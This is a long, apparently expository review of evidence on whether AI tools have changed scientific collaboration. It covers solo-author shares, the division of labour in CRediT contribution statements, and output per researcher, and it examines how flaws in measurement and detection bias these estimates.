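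Solo papers moved towards computational work and away from work with laboratory equipment. They did not move significantly towards theory, fields with plentiful data, or review articles. The result for reviews matters because they are an obvious thing to write alone with a chatbot, and many more of them could have raised the solo share without AI replacing anyone in original research.

The shift is very small, at 0.04 standard deviations. If papers follow a bell curve from the most laboratory-based to the most computational, the typical solo paper moved from the 50th percentile to just past the 51st. The comparison includes more than 300,000 papers, so the shift is easily distinguishable from chance, but it would be difficult to notice by reading the papers.

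Matsui then compared authors with at least two sampled papers. Those who wrote solo papers after 2022 covered a 23% narrower range of subjects than those who wrote joint papers. Their solo papers were no further from the subjects of their earlier collaborations than other people's new joint papers were. Matsui argues that a change of interests would have taken solo authors into new subjects, whereas authors who had handed coding and statistics to a language model would continue part of their earlier research alone.

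The second finding is better evidence than the first. Matsui measured the range of subjects only after 2022, so we can't tell whether it has narrowed. Joint papers reflect the interests of several people, so a person's solo papers would probably have covered less ground in 2015 as well. One would also expect a narrow range if authors split a single project into several thin papers.

### Established journals and everything else

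OpenAlex adds and drops journals, which can look like a change in science. Alsudais's counts from the same database suggest that the problem is serious. The number of solo articles in OpenAlex fell by about 37% between 2020 and 2022, while articles with several authors fell by about 7%. On arXiv, solo papers fell by only about 5% over the same period. Researchers in the rest of science are unlikely to have cut their solo work by more than a third so quickly. OpenAlex also stopped relying on Microsoft Academic Graph, an older database that closed at the end of 2021, and the change may have removed many solo articles from its records.

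If so, the fall in the share of single-author papers just before ChatGPT's release was partly an artefact, and the estimated trend break that followed is too large. Any series that drops steeply for a technical reason and then settles will have a positive trend break at that point.

Matsui's supplement addresses part of this by keeping only the 45,621 journals and conferences that published at least one paper in every year from 2018 to 2024. These outlets published about three-quarters of the peer-reviewed papers. Their solo share fell by 1.18 points a year before ChatGPT and by 0.42 points a year afterwards. The break of +0.75 points a year is less than half the original estimate, and the solo share is still falling. The break shrinks from +2.5 to +0.65 in engineering, but rises from −0.5 to +0.16 in the arts and humanities.

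The solo share can therefore recover in the literature as a whole while it keeps falling in established journals. Suppose established journals publish 90 of every 100 papers, 20% of them by one author, and newer outlets publish the other ten, half of them by one author. The overall solo share is 23%. If the newer outlets grow to 15 of every 100 papers and the solo share in established journals falls to 19%, the overall share rises to almost 24%.

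Solo papers could also be more common in less selective outlets because of AI. A person with a language model can write a competent paper alone but may not be able to run the large study needed for a leading journal. Established journals also take longer to publish. Most of the work they had published by 2025 began before AI agents could carry out long tasks, so their records provide little evidence of what has happened since.

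### The jump on arXiv

On arXiv, the share of single-author preprints began to rise only after Matsui's cutoff. It kept falling after ChatGPT's release, by 0.65 points in 2023 and by 1.1 points in 2024, the largest drop since 2019. It edged up to 11.2% in 2025, the first annual rise in Alsudais's series. It then reached 12.9% in the first quarter of 2026, 14.1% in the second and 17.0% in the third, compared with 11.1% in the third quarter of 2025. The rebound that Matsui found among preprints before 2025 probably came from the other servers Matsui analysed, such as SSRN and Research Square.

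Alsudais ruled out several technical explanations for the rise. The solo share rose in all eight of arXiv's subject areas in 2025 and again in early 2026, and the changing mix of subjects contributed almost nothing. Late additions of co-authors don't explain the rise either. Of 435,268 solo papers on arXiv in April 2022, only 511 had gained a co-author four years later.

In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, Contaldi (2026) followed four subjects month by month from January 2022. The study left out papers also listed under computer science so that the growth of AI research would not affect the results. It estimated the date of any break from the data instead of fixing it in advance. The growth figures in the table compare January to September 2026 with the same months of 2025.

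| Subject | Solo share, January 2022 to November 2025 | Solo share, September 2026 | Growth in solo papers | Growth in team papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28.8% | 37.7% | +70% | +33% |
| Condensed matter physics | 7.6% | 11.8% | +71% | +13% |
| Quantitative biology | 11.7% | 16.9% | +44% | −9% |
| Experimental particle physics | 23.6% | 19.9% | +28% | +6% |

Contaldi chose experimental particle physics, where large collaborations make the measurements, as the comparison group because the number of papers submitted there showed no break in 2025 or 2026. The share of solo papers showed no break either. The number of solo papers grew by 28% in 2026, after shrinking by 11% in 2025. The solo share is high for such a collaborative field, probably partly because members write up work on behalf of a whole collaboration, which Alsudais found among arXiv's "single authors".

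The share of single-author papers broke upwards in September 2025 in mathematics and in December 2025 in condensed matter physics. Contaldi links this to AI agents, several of which came out in the last quarter of 2025, and found no sign that ChatGPT affected the number of papers outside computer science. The match is close, but the plausible dates for the mathematics break run from July to November 2025, so it may have begun before those releases. Alsudais's figures also show the solo share in economics and quantitative finance rising by more than six percentage points in early 2025, although these subjects are small on arXiv and their shares vary a lot from year to year.

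Matsui found no break in physics, but by 2026 the share of single-author physics papers on arXiv was rising. Contaldi did not separate theorists from experimenters in condensed matter physics, but the absence of a break in experimental particle physics suggests that desk-based work accounts for much of the rise. A chatbot that polished prose and wrote short programs may have done little to reduce a theoretical physicist's need for a collaborator, whereas an agent that can complete a long calculation might reduce it more.

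Data from October 2026 onwards will be harder to compare because arXiv now lets each person submit at most two new papers a month. A team can spread its papers among several members, but someone working alone cannot, so the rule may lower the solo share for reasons unrelated to AI. Total submissions still rose to about 42,000 new papers in October, above September's record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

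### Whether AI replaced the missing co-authors

Matsui, Alsudais and Contaldi all infer the role of AI from dates and from differences between fields. None of them observed whether the author of a solo paper had used it. Even evidence of use would not show that AI had replaced a coauthor, because the author might already have been working alone.

A researcher may now write a paper alone that they would once have written with a colleague, which is substitution, or write one that would not otherwise have existed, which is a scale effect and displaces nobody. Contaldi's own paper has one author. An AI agent collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours, work that Contaldi estimates would otherwise have taken at least a working week. By that account the agent saved Contaldi time, and there is no sign that it replaced a collaborator.

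In mathematics and condensed matter physics, the number of solo papers rose while the number of team papers also grew. Contaldi collected the full records for mathematics for September 2025 and September 2026. Between those two months, papers rose from 3,945 to 8,203 and authors per paper fell from 2.33 to 2.09, but the number of different people who published rose from 8,267 to 13,536. Some of them may have published sooner than they otherwise would have, so the count does not show that the field has more mathematicians. But far more people published with colleagues, as well as alone, which is hard to explain if AI was simply replacing co-authors. AI could still have replaced some co-authors if team papers would otherwise have grown even faster.

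Quantitative biology is the one subject where solo papers rose and team papers fell. The growth rates imply that for every 1,000 papers in 2025, there were about 46 more solo papers and 80 fewer team papers in 2026. If every extra solo paper had started as a team project, that would account for a little over half of the drop in team papers. Contaldi did not test what caused the rest of the drop.

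#### Traces of AI in solo papers

Evidence on whether solo authors use AI more than teams is mixed. Matsui reanalysed papers from 2024 with the method of Liang and colleagues, which estimates how much of a text a language model has modified. In every arXiv subject, the estimated share was 1.7 to 3.7 percentage points higher in papers with several authors than in solo papers. Matsui argues from this that AI-polished prose alone cannot explain the rise in solo work. The result also doesn't support the idea that solo authors use language models more heavily than teams do, although the method cannot detect whether a model wrote the code or ran the statistics.

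Evidence from false references points the other way. Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist, and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports substantially higher rates of these citations in papers by one author or a small team. Solo authors may be asking language models for more help with the literature, or they may have nobody to check the reference list. In the second case, AI has replaced the drafting a colleague would have done, but not the checking.

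Invented references also raise the possibility that many of the new solo papers are bad. ArXiv introduced its limit partly because of an increase in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers. Matsui did not measure quality and accepts that paper mills, which produce papers for sale, could account for some of the excess among preprints. The break also appears in established journals, and poor preprints could not cause that, though Matsui could not check how carefully those journals review papers.

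Contaldi attributes two-thirds of the growth in mathematics papers to a larger number of authors, so a handful of people submitting in bulk cannot explain it. In September 2026, 53 people appeared on more than five mathematics papers each, up from three people a year earlier, but their papers were a small part of the total. These figures show that the increase is widespread, but they don't measure the quality of the papers.

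#### Mathematicians and economists who disclose their use

Some authors state that they used AI, which is better evidence of AI use than a paper's date. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, examined all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. The share that disclosed AI use rose from 4.75% in March to 24.14% in August. The share that disclosed substantive help, such as constructing a proof, rose from 1.39% to 14.09%. Solo papers in mathematics were also increasing fastest in these months.

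Jin and colleagues do not report how many of these papers had one author, but their counts allow a rough estimate of team size. The 1,712 papers with substantive AI help had 2,764 different authors, about 84% of whom appeared on only one. This implies roughly two authors per paper, close to the average for all mathematics papers in September 2026. If AI mainly enabled mathematicians to work without co-authors, the papers in which it did the most mathematics should have noticeably fewer authors than the rest. The similar averages are evidence against this idea but do not refute it, because many of the papers could still have had one author, as in the example of the ten papers.

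Fourie studied economics working papers, the drafts that economists circulate before publication, from 23 universities, central banks and other institutions and from arXiv. Among about 16,300 papers issued since the start of 2023, solo papers disclosed AI use more often than papers by teams of any size. But among economists with at least two papers in the sample, the same person was no more likely to disclose AI use on a solo paper than on a joint one. This comparison removes differences between people who like to work alone and people who don't, so the raw difference seems to come from who writes alone. There was no sign that economists turn to AI in order to work alone.

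Papers that disclosed AI use did not have fewer authors either. Fourie found that they had about 0.24 more authors than other papers by the same economist, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Only 544 papers in the within-person comparison disclosed AI use, and most came from a few series.

Solo authors may also find it harder to disclose AI use. When a team reports that it used AI, readers can't tell which member did, but on a solo paper they know who it was. If economists hide their use more often on solo papers for this reason, the comparison would undercount AI use on them.

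Alsudais suggests following individual researchers to see whether those who adopt AI become more likely to publish alone. Fourie's comparison comes closest, but it looks at different projects by the same person and does not measure change over time. A stronger test would use records of who uses AI and when, such as a university's software licences, and track those people's solo and joint papers. If solo papers rose while joint papers fell by a similar number, AI would probably have replaced co-authors. If joint papers held steady, the extra solo papers would be additional work.

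## Who does what inside a team

AI can change how a team works without changing its author list. Suppose five members of the lab of six used to write parts of every paper, and now two of them draft each paper with a language model while the other three stay at the bench. The paper still has six authors, but its contribution statement may list fewer of them as writers.

### What a contribution statement records

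Many journals publish contribution statements, often using CRediT's 14 roles. CRediT was introduced in 2015 and approved as a formal standard in 2022, according to *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, 2026). *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) reports that about 850,000 papers from 2024 carried CRediT roles, or 22.5% of that year's papers with full text in one large database.

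*Documenting contributions to scholarly articles using CRediT and tenzing* describes how authors at *eLife* and the PLOS journals tick a box for each role that each person filled. NISO, the standards body responsible for CRediT, says in *For researchers* that the submitting author usually assigns the roles, ideally after agreeing them with everyone else. Several people can hold the same role. Journals may ask whether each person's part was leading, equal or supporting, but the CRediT standard doesn't include this.

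The most serious omission from contribution statements is how much time each person spent. Someone who wrote code for six months and someone who fixed a bug in one afternoon can both tick "software". The statement in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) credits all four authors with software, formal analysis and validation, so a reader can't tell who wrote most of the code.

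Author credits can be a poor measure of the labour AI saves. If a language model cuts a programmer's work from six months to six weeks, the programmer still gets the same credit, so the saving isn't recorded. But if a colleague stops reading the final draft because a chatbot now catches the errors, a writing credit may disappear even though the chatbot saved only an hour's work.

Credits also depend on what co-authors agree to say about each other. According to *Using the contributor role taxonomy (CRediT) as a tool*, the US National Institutes of Health asks researchers in authorship disputes to fill in the 14 roles for everyone involved, so co-authors evidently don't always agree on who did what.

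### Why a task might need fewer people

Bianchini and Coroama model the number of people who work on a single task, such as drafting the paper. The output of the task, Y, depends on the number of team members who contribute, n, and on the capabilities that a language model gives each of them, C:

Y = f(n, C)

Their main assumption is that the language model partly replaces what colleagues would have brought to the task. Adding a person is therefore worth less when C is higher:

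∂²Y/∂n∂C < 0

Adding people also takes time, because they have to discuss the work and reconcile their versions of it. If Γ(n, C) is the cost of this coordination, the team chooses the n that maximises

f(n, C) − Γ(n, C)

Suppose the first person to work on a draft adds 10 units of value, the second 6, the third 3 and the fourth 1, and that coordinating with each person after the first takes away 2 units. The team stops at three people, because a fourth would add less than coordination takes away. If a language model then improves the prose and points out gaps in the argument, the second person might add only 4 units and the third only 1, so the team stops at two.

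A language model could also make coordination easier, for instance by merging everyone's comments. If the burden of coordination fell from 2 units to half a unit, the third person would be worth including again. Bianchini and Coroama's prediction holds only if any such reduction is too small to cancel the first effect.

The prediction depends on the assumption that a language model replaces colleagues' input, and the theoretical model does not derive that assumption. If the lab's program suggested a thousand possible analyses, a second person to judge them might become more valuable, which would raise the best number of contributors.

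Bianchini and Coroama also expect language models to let people specialise. Researchers often join a stage of a project only to supply one piece of knowledge. For example, the biologist who designed an experiment sits in on the analysis to explain why the lab discarded some images, and the analyst helps with the writing to explain what a result means. A language model can supply some of that knowledge to whoever is doing the task. It can also make handoffs easier by documenting code or explaining an analysis in plain words. The biologist and the analyst can then each stick to their own part.

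In the model, each person takes part in a set of tasks. When handoffs become easier, these sets shrink and overlap less. People would become able to do more kinds of work but would do fewer. The biologist could now write the code and the analyst could write the introduction, but the paper needs each written only once.

### Tasks that open and tasks that close

Agrawal and colleagues' second model covers a whole field in which everyone has AI but people differ in their other skills. AI opens a task to more people when it reduces the need for narrow technical expertise. Their example is the social sciences, where AI tools could let researchers without much statistical training analyse data. AI closes a task when it helps only people who already have a scarce skill. In theoretical physics, it might mainly benefit those who can formulate good hypotheses and push everyone else out of that work.

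In this model, output depends heavily on the tasks with the fewest people, so it rises most when more people become able to do a task that few could do before. AI can also draw people away from the tasks that need them. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that in materials science it attracts researchers to designing new materials and leaves too few to make them.

When AI opens or closes a task, it changes how many people in a field could do it, whereas Bianchini and Coroama's model covers how many people a team uses for it. If fewer authors are credited with data analysis, AI may have closed the task to all but a few experts, or opened it so widely that anyone can do it alone. Contribution statements can't distinguish these two cases.

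Zheng and colleagues studied the publication histories of 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedicine, and found that the share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% in 2022 to 35.5% in 2025. Among scientists whose papers showed strong signs of AI writing, the range of fields they published in depended less on their collaborators' range than it did for other scientists, and the link weakened further after 2022. Some of these scientists may be entering new fields without recruiting an expert in them.

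Those scientists already published more widely before 2023, though, so selection explains part of the difference. Most researchers also seem to be bringing in more outsiders, since the share of papers with at least one collaborator from another field rose from 70.1% to 76.0% between 2022 and 2025. Easier access to a field may make people more willing to work with someone in it.

### The test on PLOS ONE

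Bianchini and Coroama tested their predictions on 117,211 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in *PLOS ONE*, which requires CRediT statements, while some other journals only recommend them. They left out solo papers, which have no division of labour, and papers with more than 100 authors. They then grouped the 14 CRediT roles into six task areas and calculated the share of each paper's authors credited in each area.

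| Task area | Roles | Share of authors, 2018–19 | Share of authors, 2024–25 | Adjusted change, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Conceptualization, methodology | 66.5% | 65.1% | −2.6 points |
| Data and coding | Data curation, software | 39.9% | 42.6% | About zero |
| Execution | Formal analysis, investigation, validation, visualization | 67.7% | 65.7% | −0.9 points |
| Writing | Original draft, review and editing | 77.8% | 79.2% | −2.7 points |
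| Coordination | Supervision, project administration | 39.4% | 39.2% | −1.4 points |
| Funding and resources | Funding acquisition, resources | 30.9% | 29.3% | Little change |

The last column adjusts for field, team size, the number of countries on the paper, and the members' past publications and years of experience. Bianchini and Coroama also fitted a straight line to each area's figures from 2018 to 2021 and tested whether the later years departed from it. Every area except funding and resources fell below its line. Funding and resources also departed from its line, but only because its 2018 figure was unusually high.

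These changes are small. In a team of ten, a fall of 2.6 points means about one fewer ideation credit in every four papers. The fall in writing is almost the same size, and the fall in execution is one credit in eleven papers. A team of six, which is closer to the average here, would lose one ideation credit in about six papers.

The fall in writing also depends on the starting point. The share of authors with a writing credit rose until 2022 and then fell, but after adjustment it was still 0.8 points higher in 2024–25 than in 2018–19. To conclude that language models reduced participation in writing, we have to assume that the share would otherwise have kept rising, or at least not fallen. It was already near 80%, so it had little room to rise further. The evidence for a fall in ideation is stronger, because participation was stable until 2022 and, after adjustment, was 2.2 points lower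 in 2024–25 than in 2018–19.

By 2025 authors were credited in about 0.08 fewer task areas on average than in 2022, down from about 3.2. For a team of ten, that is about eight fewer credits across ten papers. Bianchini and Coroama treat this as evidence of specialisation in addition to the fall in participation, but it is largely the same result counted differently, because the average number of areas per author on a paper is the sum of the six shares. The shares for 2018–19 add up to 3.22, the average Bianchini and Coroama report for those years, and the four falls in the last column add up to 0.076.

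They also measured how much co-authors' credits overlapped. For each pair, they divided the number of areas in which both had a credit by the number in which at least one did. The average was 0.52 in 2018–19, and by 2025 it was 0.018 lower than in 2022. But overlap tends to fall when authors have fewer credits, even if nobody has deliberately divided up the work.

#### Differences between fields

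Bianchini and Coroama repeated the analysis for eight measures in each of 21 fields, or 168 combinations. By a count of their results, 33 departed from the earlier trend at the usual 5% level, when chance alone would produce roughly 8 to 14. Medicine, by far the largest field, changed on all eight measures and economics on six. Business, decision sciences and the health professions did not change on any. The tests detect departures in either direction, so a change does not necessarily mean that fewer people took part.

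The fields where the division of labour within teams changed only partly match those where the share of solo papers did. Matsui found one of the largest breaks in the solo share in business, where the division of labour shows no change. Economics matches better, since authors there also became more likely to publish alone than the earlier trend implied. The *PLOS ONE* samples outside medicine are often small, with only 1,505 papers in business, so a modest change could easily go unnoticed.

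### New teams and established teams

The changes came almost entirely from new teams. Bianchini and Coroama call a team established if exactly the same people have published together before, and new otherwise. Three people who have written a paper with a fourth colleague therefore count as a new team the first time they publish without that colleague. About 87% of the papers came from new teams.

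In new teams, the share of authors credited with writing fell by 3.0 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. The share credited with ideation fell by 2.7 points, coordination by 1.6 and execution by 1.0. Established teams did not measurably depart from their earlier trends in any of the six areas, though their 14,983 papers were too few to rule out a small change. In a direct comparison, participation in ideation, execution and coordination fell by about two points more in new teams than in established ones.

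Bianchini and Coroama attribute this to habit. An established team has already settled who does what, and changing that means renegotiating responsibilities and perhaps credit. Its members may use language models to do their usual tasks faster without changing who does them. A new team has to divide the work anyway, so it can take language models into account from the start.

But established teams were also smaller, averaging about four members in 2018–19 compared with about seven for new teams. A team of four where nearly everyone writes may have few marginal contributors to lose, whatever its history. The study also compares different teams before and after ChatGPT, because only 213 established teams published in the journal in both periods.

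A further test by Bianchini and Coroama gives the habit explanation only partial support. They divided new teams by the share of members who had worked together before. If habit holds teams back, teams with many former collaborators should have changed less than teams of strangers. Participation in execution followed this pattern, but participation in writing and the overlap between co-authors fell below trend even where between half and three-quarters of the members had worked together before. Perhaps only an unchanged team keeps its routines, or something other than routine may separate unchanged teams from new ones.

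### A second study of mostly the same papers

Zheng and colleagues analysed the CRediT statements of 137,120 multi-author papers, again from 2018 to 2025. PLOS journals published 128,613 of them, so up to 85% of the papers may also be in Bianchini and Coroama's sample. The second study therefore checks the first one's methods but adds little new evidence about the rest of science.

Zheng and colleagues' results support Bianchini and Coroama's basic finding. The average number of CRediT roles per author fell from 4.78 in 2022 to 4.56 in 2025, mainly because fewer co-authors shared the same role. The average overlap between co-authors' roles rose from 0.371 in 2020 to 0.379 in 2022, then fell to 0.357 in 2025. Roles per author fell by almost 5%, compared with 2.5% for Bianchini and Coroama's task areas, partly because Zheng and colleagues kept the 14 roles separate. An author who stops doing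 formal analysis but still does lab work has one fewer role in Zheng and colleagues' count, but keeps the execution credit in Bianchini and Coroama's.

Zheng and colleagues also measured the share of papers with at least one person in each role. Between 2020–2022 and 2023–2025, the share rose from 40.6% to 43.4% for software and from 54.1% to 55.2% for validation. It fell for conceptualization, investigation, formal analysis, data curation, supervision, project administration and funding acquisition. Bianchini and Coroama's result for data and coding may therefore be flat because software roles grew while data curation declined.

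The growth in software roles suggests that some teams now write code for work they would once have done by hand or not at all. Papers with more AI-like text were also more likely to list software and validation roles, after adjustment for field, year and number of authors. The odds of a software role were 47% higher for a paper written entirely by AI than for one with no AI text, which implies that the odds were only about 8% higher at the average AI score for 2025. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may now spend more effort checking what AI produces. But CRediT's validation role covers any check that results can be reproduced, and it rose by only about one point.

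The studies differ more on what "specialisation" means. Zheng and colleagues compared the real combinations of roles with random ones, which they made by shuffling the roles within each paper while keeping the number of roles per author and authors per role the same. The real combinations became more like the random ones, especially after 2022. If researchers were concentrating on what they do best, one might expect stable combinations, such as software with formal analysis. Authors seem to hold fewer roles than before, but in less predictable combinations.

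### Whether AI caused the change

ChatGPT became available to nearly every scientist at once, so neither study has an untreated group. Bianchini and Coroama cite a survey of more than 2,400 researchers in which 80% used general-purpose chatbots. They tried to identify AI users from the text of their papers but gave up because the detectors flagged too many papers from before ChatGPT. Zheng and colleagues did score the text, and found the same fall in overlap in papers with strong and weak signs of AI writing. This fits poorly with AI as the cause, though scientists who write without AI may still use it for code.

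The pattern across tasks is a more serious problem. Bianchini and Coroama cite OpenAI figures on researchers' use of ChatGPT in June and July 2026. Writing and communication made up more than 30% of requests, generating ideas and hypotheses about 7%, and research administration less than 2%. Yet participation in ideation fell almost as much as in writing, and participation in coordination fell more than in execution. Participation in coding, where a language model can most obviously stand in for a colleague, ended up at its 2022 level.

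A change in crediting customs would explain this pattern at least as well. If authors became less willing to give credit out of courtesy, the first credits to disappear would be for vaguely defined contributions, such as joining early discussions, commenting on a draft or supervising from a distance. Software credits would change less, since it is usually clear who wrote the code. The decline in papers that credit anyone with conceptualization also supports this explanation. Somebody must have conceived every paper, so if the role is missing, the most likely reason is how the authors filled in the form.

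No one has measured whether customs changed, but they could have. CRediT became a formal standard in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, and *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* argues that describing contributions openly can reinforce new norms in a discipline. The best evidence against this explanation is that established teams barely changed, though a new custom should have reached them too. But those teams may simply reuse the contribution statement from their last paper.

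Ben-Zion and colleagues' counts of first authors in Asia and Europe show that the mix of authors also changed. Bianchini and Coroama adjust for how many countries appear on a paper but not for which ones. If laboratories in different countries differ in whom they credit, some of the change could come from the shift in the mix of countries.

### Substitution, augmentation or both

If AI did cause the fall in participation, the language model is substituting for a colleague within a task. In most cases the colleague remains an author and keeps their other tasks, although the average team in the sample also became slightly smaller. The statements don't record how long the remaining contributors worked, so it is impossible to tell whether AI also saved labour. Two people might now spend as long on a draft as three did before.

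The data are also consistent with augmentation. An author freed from commenting on drafts may be running an experiment for another paper, which the first paper's contribution statement would not show. The growth in software roles seems to reflect new work. Substitution and augmentation are probably both present, but the evidence for substitution is weak, and neither study shows that teams needed less work in total.

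Bianchini and Coroama propose collecting better data with CRediT-AIR, an extended contribution statement that scores AI's involvement in each role from 0 for none to 5 for work that AI did largely by itself. In the statement for their own paper, AI scores 3 for formal analysis, for which Coroama is the only credited author, and 0 for supervision. With thousands of such statements, researchers could test whether teams that rely heavily on AI for a task assign fewer people to it than similar teams that don't. The scores would depend on authors reporting their AI use honestly, and the statements would still not include hours worked.

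## Output per researcher and the demand for junior researchers and specialists

Counting each person's papers is the simplest way to find out whether researchers use the time AI saves them to do more research. AI users publish more than other researchers, three times as much in the largest study. But people who publish a lot are more likely to be classified as AI users, because each extra paper is another chance to show signs of AI use.

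### Three times as many papers

Hao and colleagues found that researchers who had used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who had not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. The comparison covers 5.4 million researchers in six natural sciences and mostly predates ChatGPT. It counts people as AI users if they have published a paper that used AI, so prolific researchers are more likely to be counted even if AI does not help them.

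In a group of ten researchers who always write alone, nine might have published two papers each and the tenth 22, an average of four. If one of the 40 papers, picked at random, uses AI, there is a 55% chance that the prolific researcher wrote it. The expected output of the "AI user" is therefore 13 papers, more than three times the group's average, even though AI has not raised anyone's output. This kind of selection could in principle explain the whole gap.

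Hao and colleagues tried to rule this out by repeating the comparison for people who had published every year for at least five years, which removes those who published once or twice and left. The ratio fell to 2.40, and it was 2.41 for people who had done so for at least ten years. Both checks still compare prolific scientists with less prolific ones.

One study matched 11,019 scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar early records but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users published 9.61% more papers a year and received 24.45% more citations. Scientists who started using AI in their fifth year also did better than their matches.

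A gain of 9.61% is about a twentieth of the raw gap of 202%. The two figures describe different groups of people, so the fraction is only a rough guide to how much of the gap is due to selection. Even 9.61% may be too high, because the comparison group contains only people who never used AI. It excludes, for example, a scientist who did well after the third year and wrote an AI paper in the eighth, so it has too few productive people. Hao and colleagues write that AI contributes to the advantage but that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

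### Output after adopting a language model

The best-known estimate of how language models affect researchers' output comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues' 2025 *Science* paper, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. To learn what machine-written abstracts look like, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies in the two versions. They dated each author's adoption of a language model to the first preprint whose abstract resembled the rewritten ones, then compared the author's monthly output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had no such abstract.

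Output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 59.8% on SSRN, which mainly covers the social sciences and law. The gains were largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% on arXiv and 89% on both bioRxiv and SSRN. For authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, they ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that language models help most where writing in English takes the most effort. They say their study does not identify cause and effect.

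A more specific problem is that the adoption date itself depends on output, as Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) show in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance that it flags at least one of the n papers an author submits in a month is

1 − (1 − p)^n

which rises with n. Authors therefore tend to "adopt" in a busy month. The months before adoption are unusual too, because by definition the detector flagged nothing in them. Suppose an author submits μ papers in an average month and their timing is random. The expected number in the month before adoption is only μ(1 − p), since that month cannot contain a flagged paper. After adoption there is no such restriction, and the expected number is μ again. Compared with the month before adoption, output therefore appears to rise by

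1/(1 − p) − 1

even if the language model has no effect. With p at 0.2, the false gain is 25%. With p at 0.3, it is 43%.

Renault and colleagues then repeated the arXiv analysis, replacing the detector with rules that could not identify who had adopted a language model. The percentages below are converted from their average estimates for the 17 months after "adoption".

| What marks an author's first "AI" paper | Apparent rise in output |
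|---|---|
| The rebuilt detector | 43% |
| An abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find" | 45% |
| A random flag | 35% |
| The rebuilt detector, applied to 2020–2022 | 12% |

The last figure is smaller because the detector flagged fewer papers before ChatGPT existed. This method would produce a large gain whether or not language models affect output, though Renault and colleagues do not argue that the models have no effect. The differences between groups of authors are also suspect. If the detector flags more papers by authors writing in a second language, their false gain will be larger.

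Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, studied journal articles in economics, psychology and other social sciences. They chose twelve words and word stems that had become at least three times as common between 2021 and 2025. They classed researchers as AI-assisted if these words made up a larger share of their titles and abstracts after ChatGPT's release than before. They then matched 53,709 AI-assisted researchers with an equal number of others with similar publication records up to 2022. The AI-assisted researchers published 19% more than their matches in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. Since the researchers averaged 0.64 papers in 2022, a 72% gain is a little under half a paper a year.

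This design probably has a similar weakness, although it does not depend on the month of a first detection. Most of the chosen words were rare before 2022, and an author who had never used them counts as AI-assisted if one appears in a single later paper. If each later paper has a 20% chance of containing one, an author with two papers has a 36% chance of joining the AI-assisted group and an author with six has a 74% chance. The words also became more common every year, so extra papers in 2025 would raise an author's chance of joining the group by more than extra papers in 2023. The false gain would therefore grow over time, as the estimates do. Filimonovic and colleagues tried other definitions and got gains of 52% to 88% for 2025, but any definition that depends on finding the words in later papers has the same problem.

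Measuring total output avoids the problem because it doesn't require identifying who used AI. Contaldi found that arXiv papers outside computer science grew by 8.1% a year between January 2022 and November 2025, close to the archive's long-run rate. If a quarter of authors had each written 36% more, the total would have risen by 9%, more than a normal year's growth. A rise of that size should have been visible, unless it came gradually or underlying growth was slowing.

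The number of papers outside computer science was 17% above trend from December 2025 to September 2026, after the release of more capable AI agents. In mathematics, the average number of papers per author in a single month rose from 1.11 in September 2025 to 1.27 a year later. This increase accounts for only 18% of the growth in mathematics papers.

A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers reported large gains from AI in a materials laboratory, but it cannot be used as evidence because MIT, where he was a doctoral student, disowned it in 2025.

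### When more papers mean more science

A lab that splits one study into two papers has doubled its output without learning anything more. Extra papers add to science only if they report results that are correct, reasonably new and worth the time of the people who check and read them.

Kusumegi and colleagues measured quality by whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among papers without signs of language model use, those with longer sentences and words were more likely to have been published, but among papers with such signs, they were less likely. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference followed the same pattern. Complex prose used to be weak evidence of careful work, but a language model can now produce it for any paper. The reversal does not mean that papers written with AI are worse on average,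 because it comes from comparing complex papers with simpler ones within each group.

Journal submissions give a more direct view, because editors judge the papers. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) analysed submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal. The journal received 42% more submissions in the two years to November 2025 than in the two years before. The researchers scored each abstract with a commercial AI detector and found that the number of submissions with little or no AI writing fell, so papers with more AI writing account for the growth. The table covers submissions since ChatGPT's release.

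| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers with AI scores above 30% made up a quarter of submissions but received only 11% of the invitations to revise. The gap partly reflects differences between authors. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared submissions by the same author, the AI score no longer had a significant effect on the editors' decisions. Authors who rely heavily on AI may write weaker papers even without it.

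Incentives also seem to matter. Gartenberg and colleagues identified 48 business schools that had published more in a set of leading journals after a university ranking began to count those journals in 2005. After ChatGPT's release, AI-written submissions rose more at these schools than at 48 others with similar earlier records. They acknowledge that their measure of incentives is noisy, but pressure to publish probably has some influence on how people use the time AI saves.

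The extra submissions also create work for editors and reviewers. Editors read every paper that gets past the first checks, and the journal sent 144 of the 473 most heavily AI-written papers to reviewers. If an author saves a week, science saves time overall only if editors and reviewers spend less than a week on the resulting paper. None of the estimates of output per researcher accounts for this extra work.

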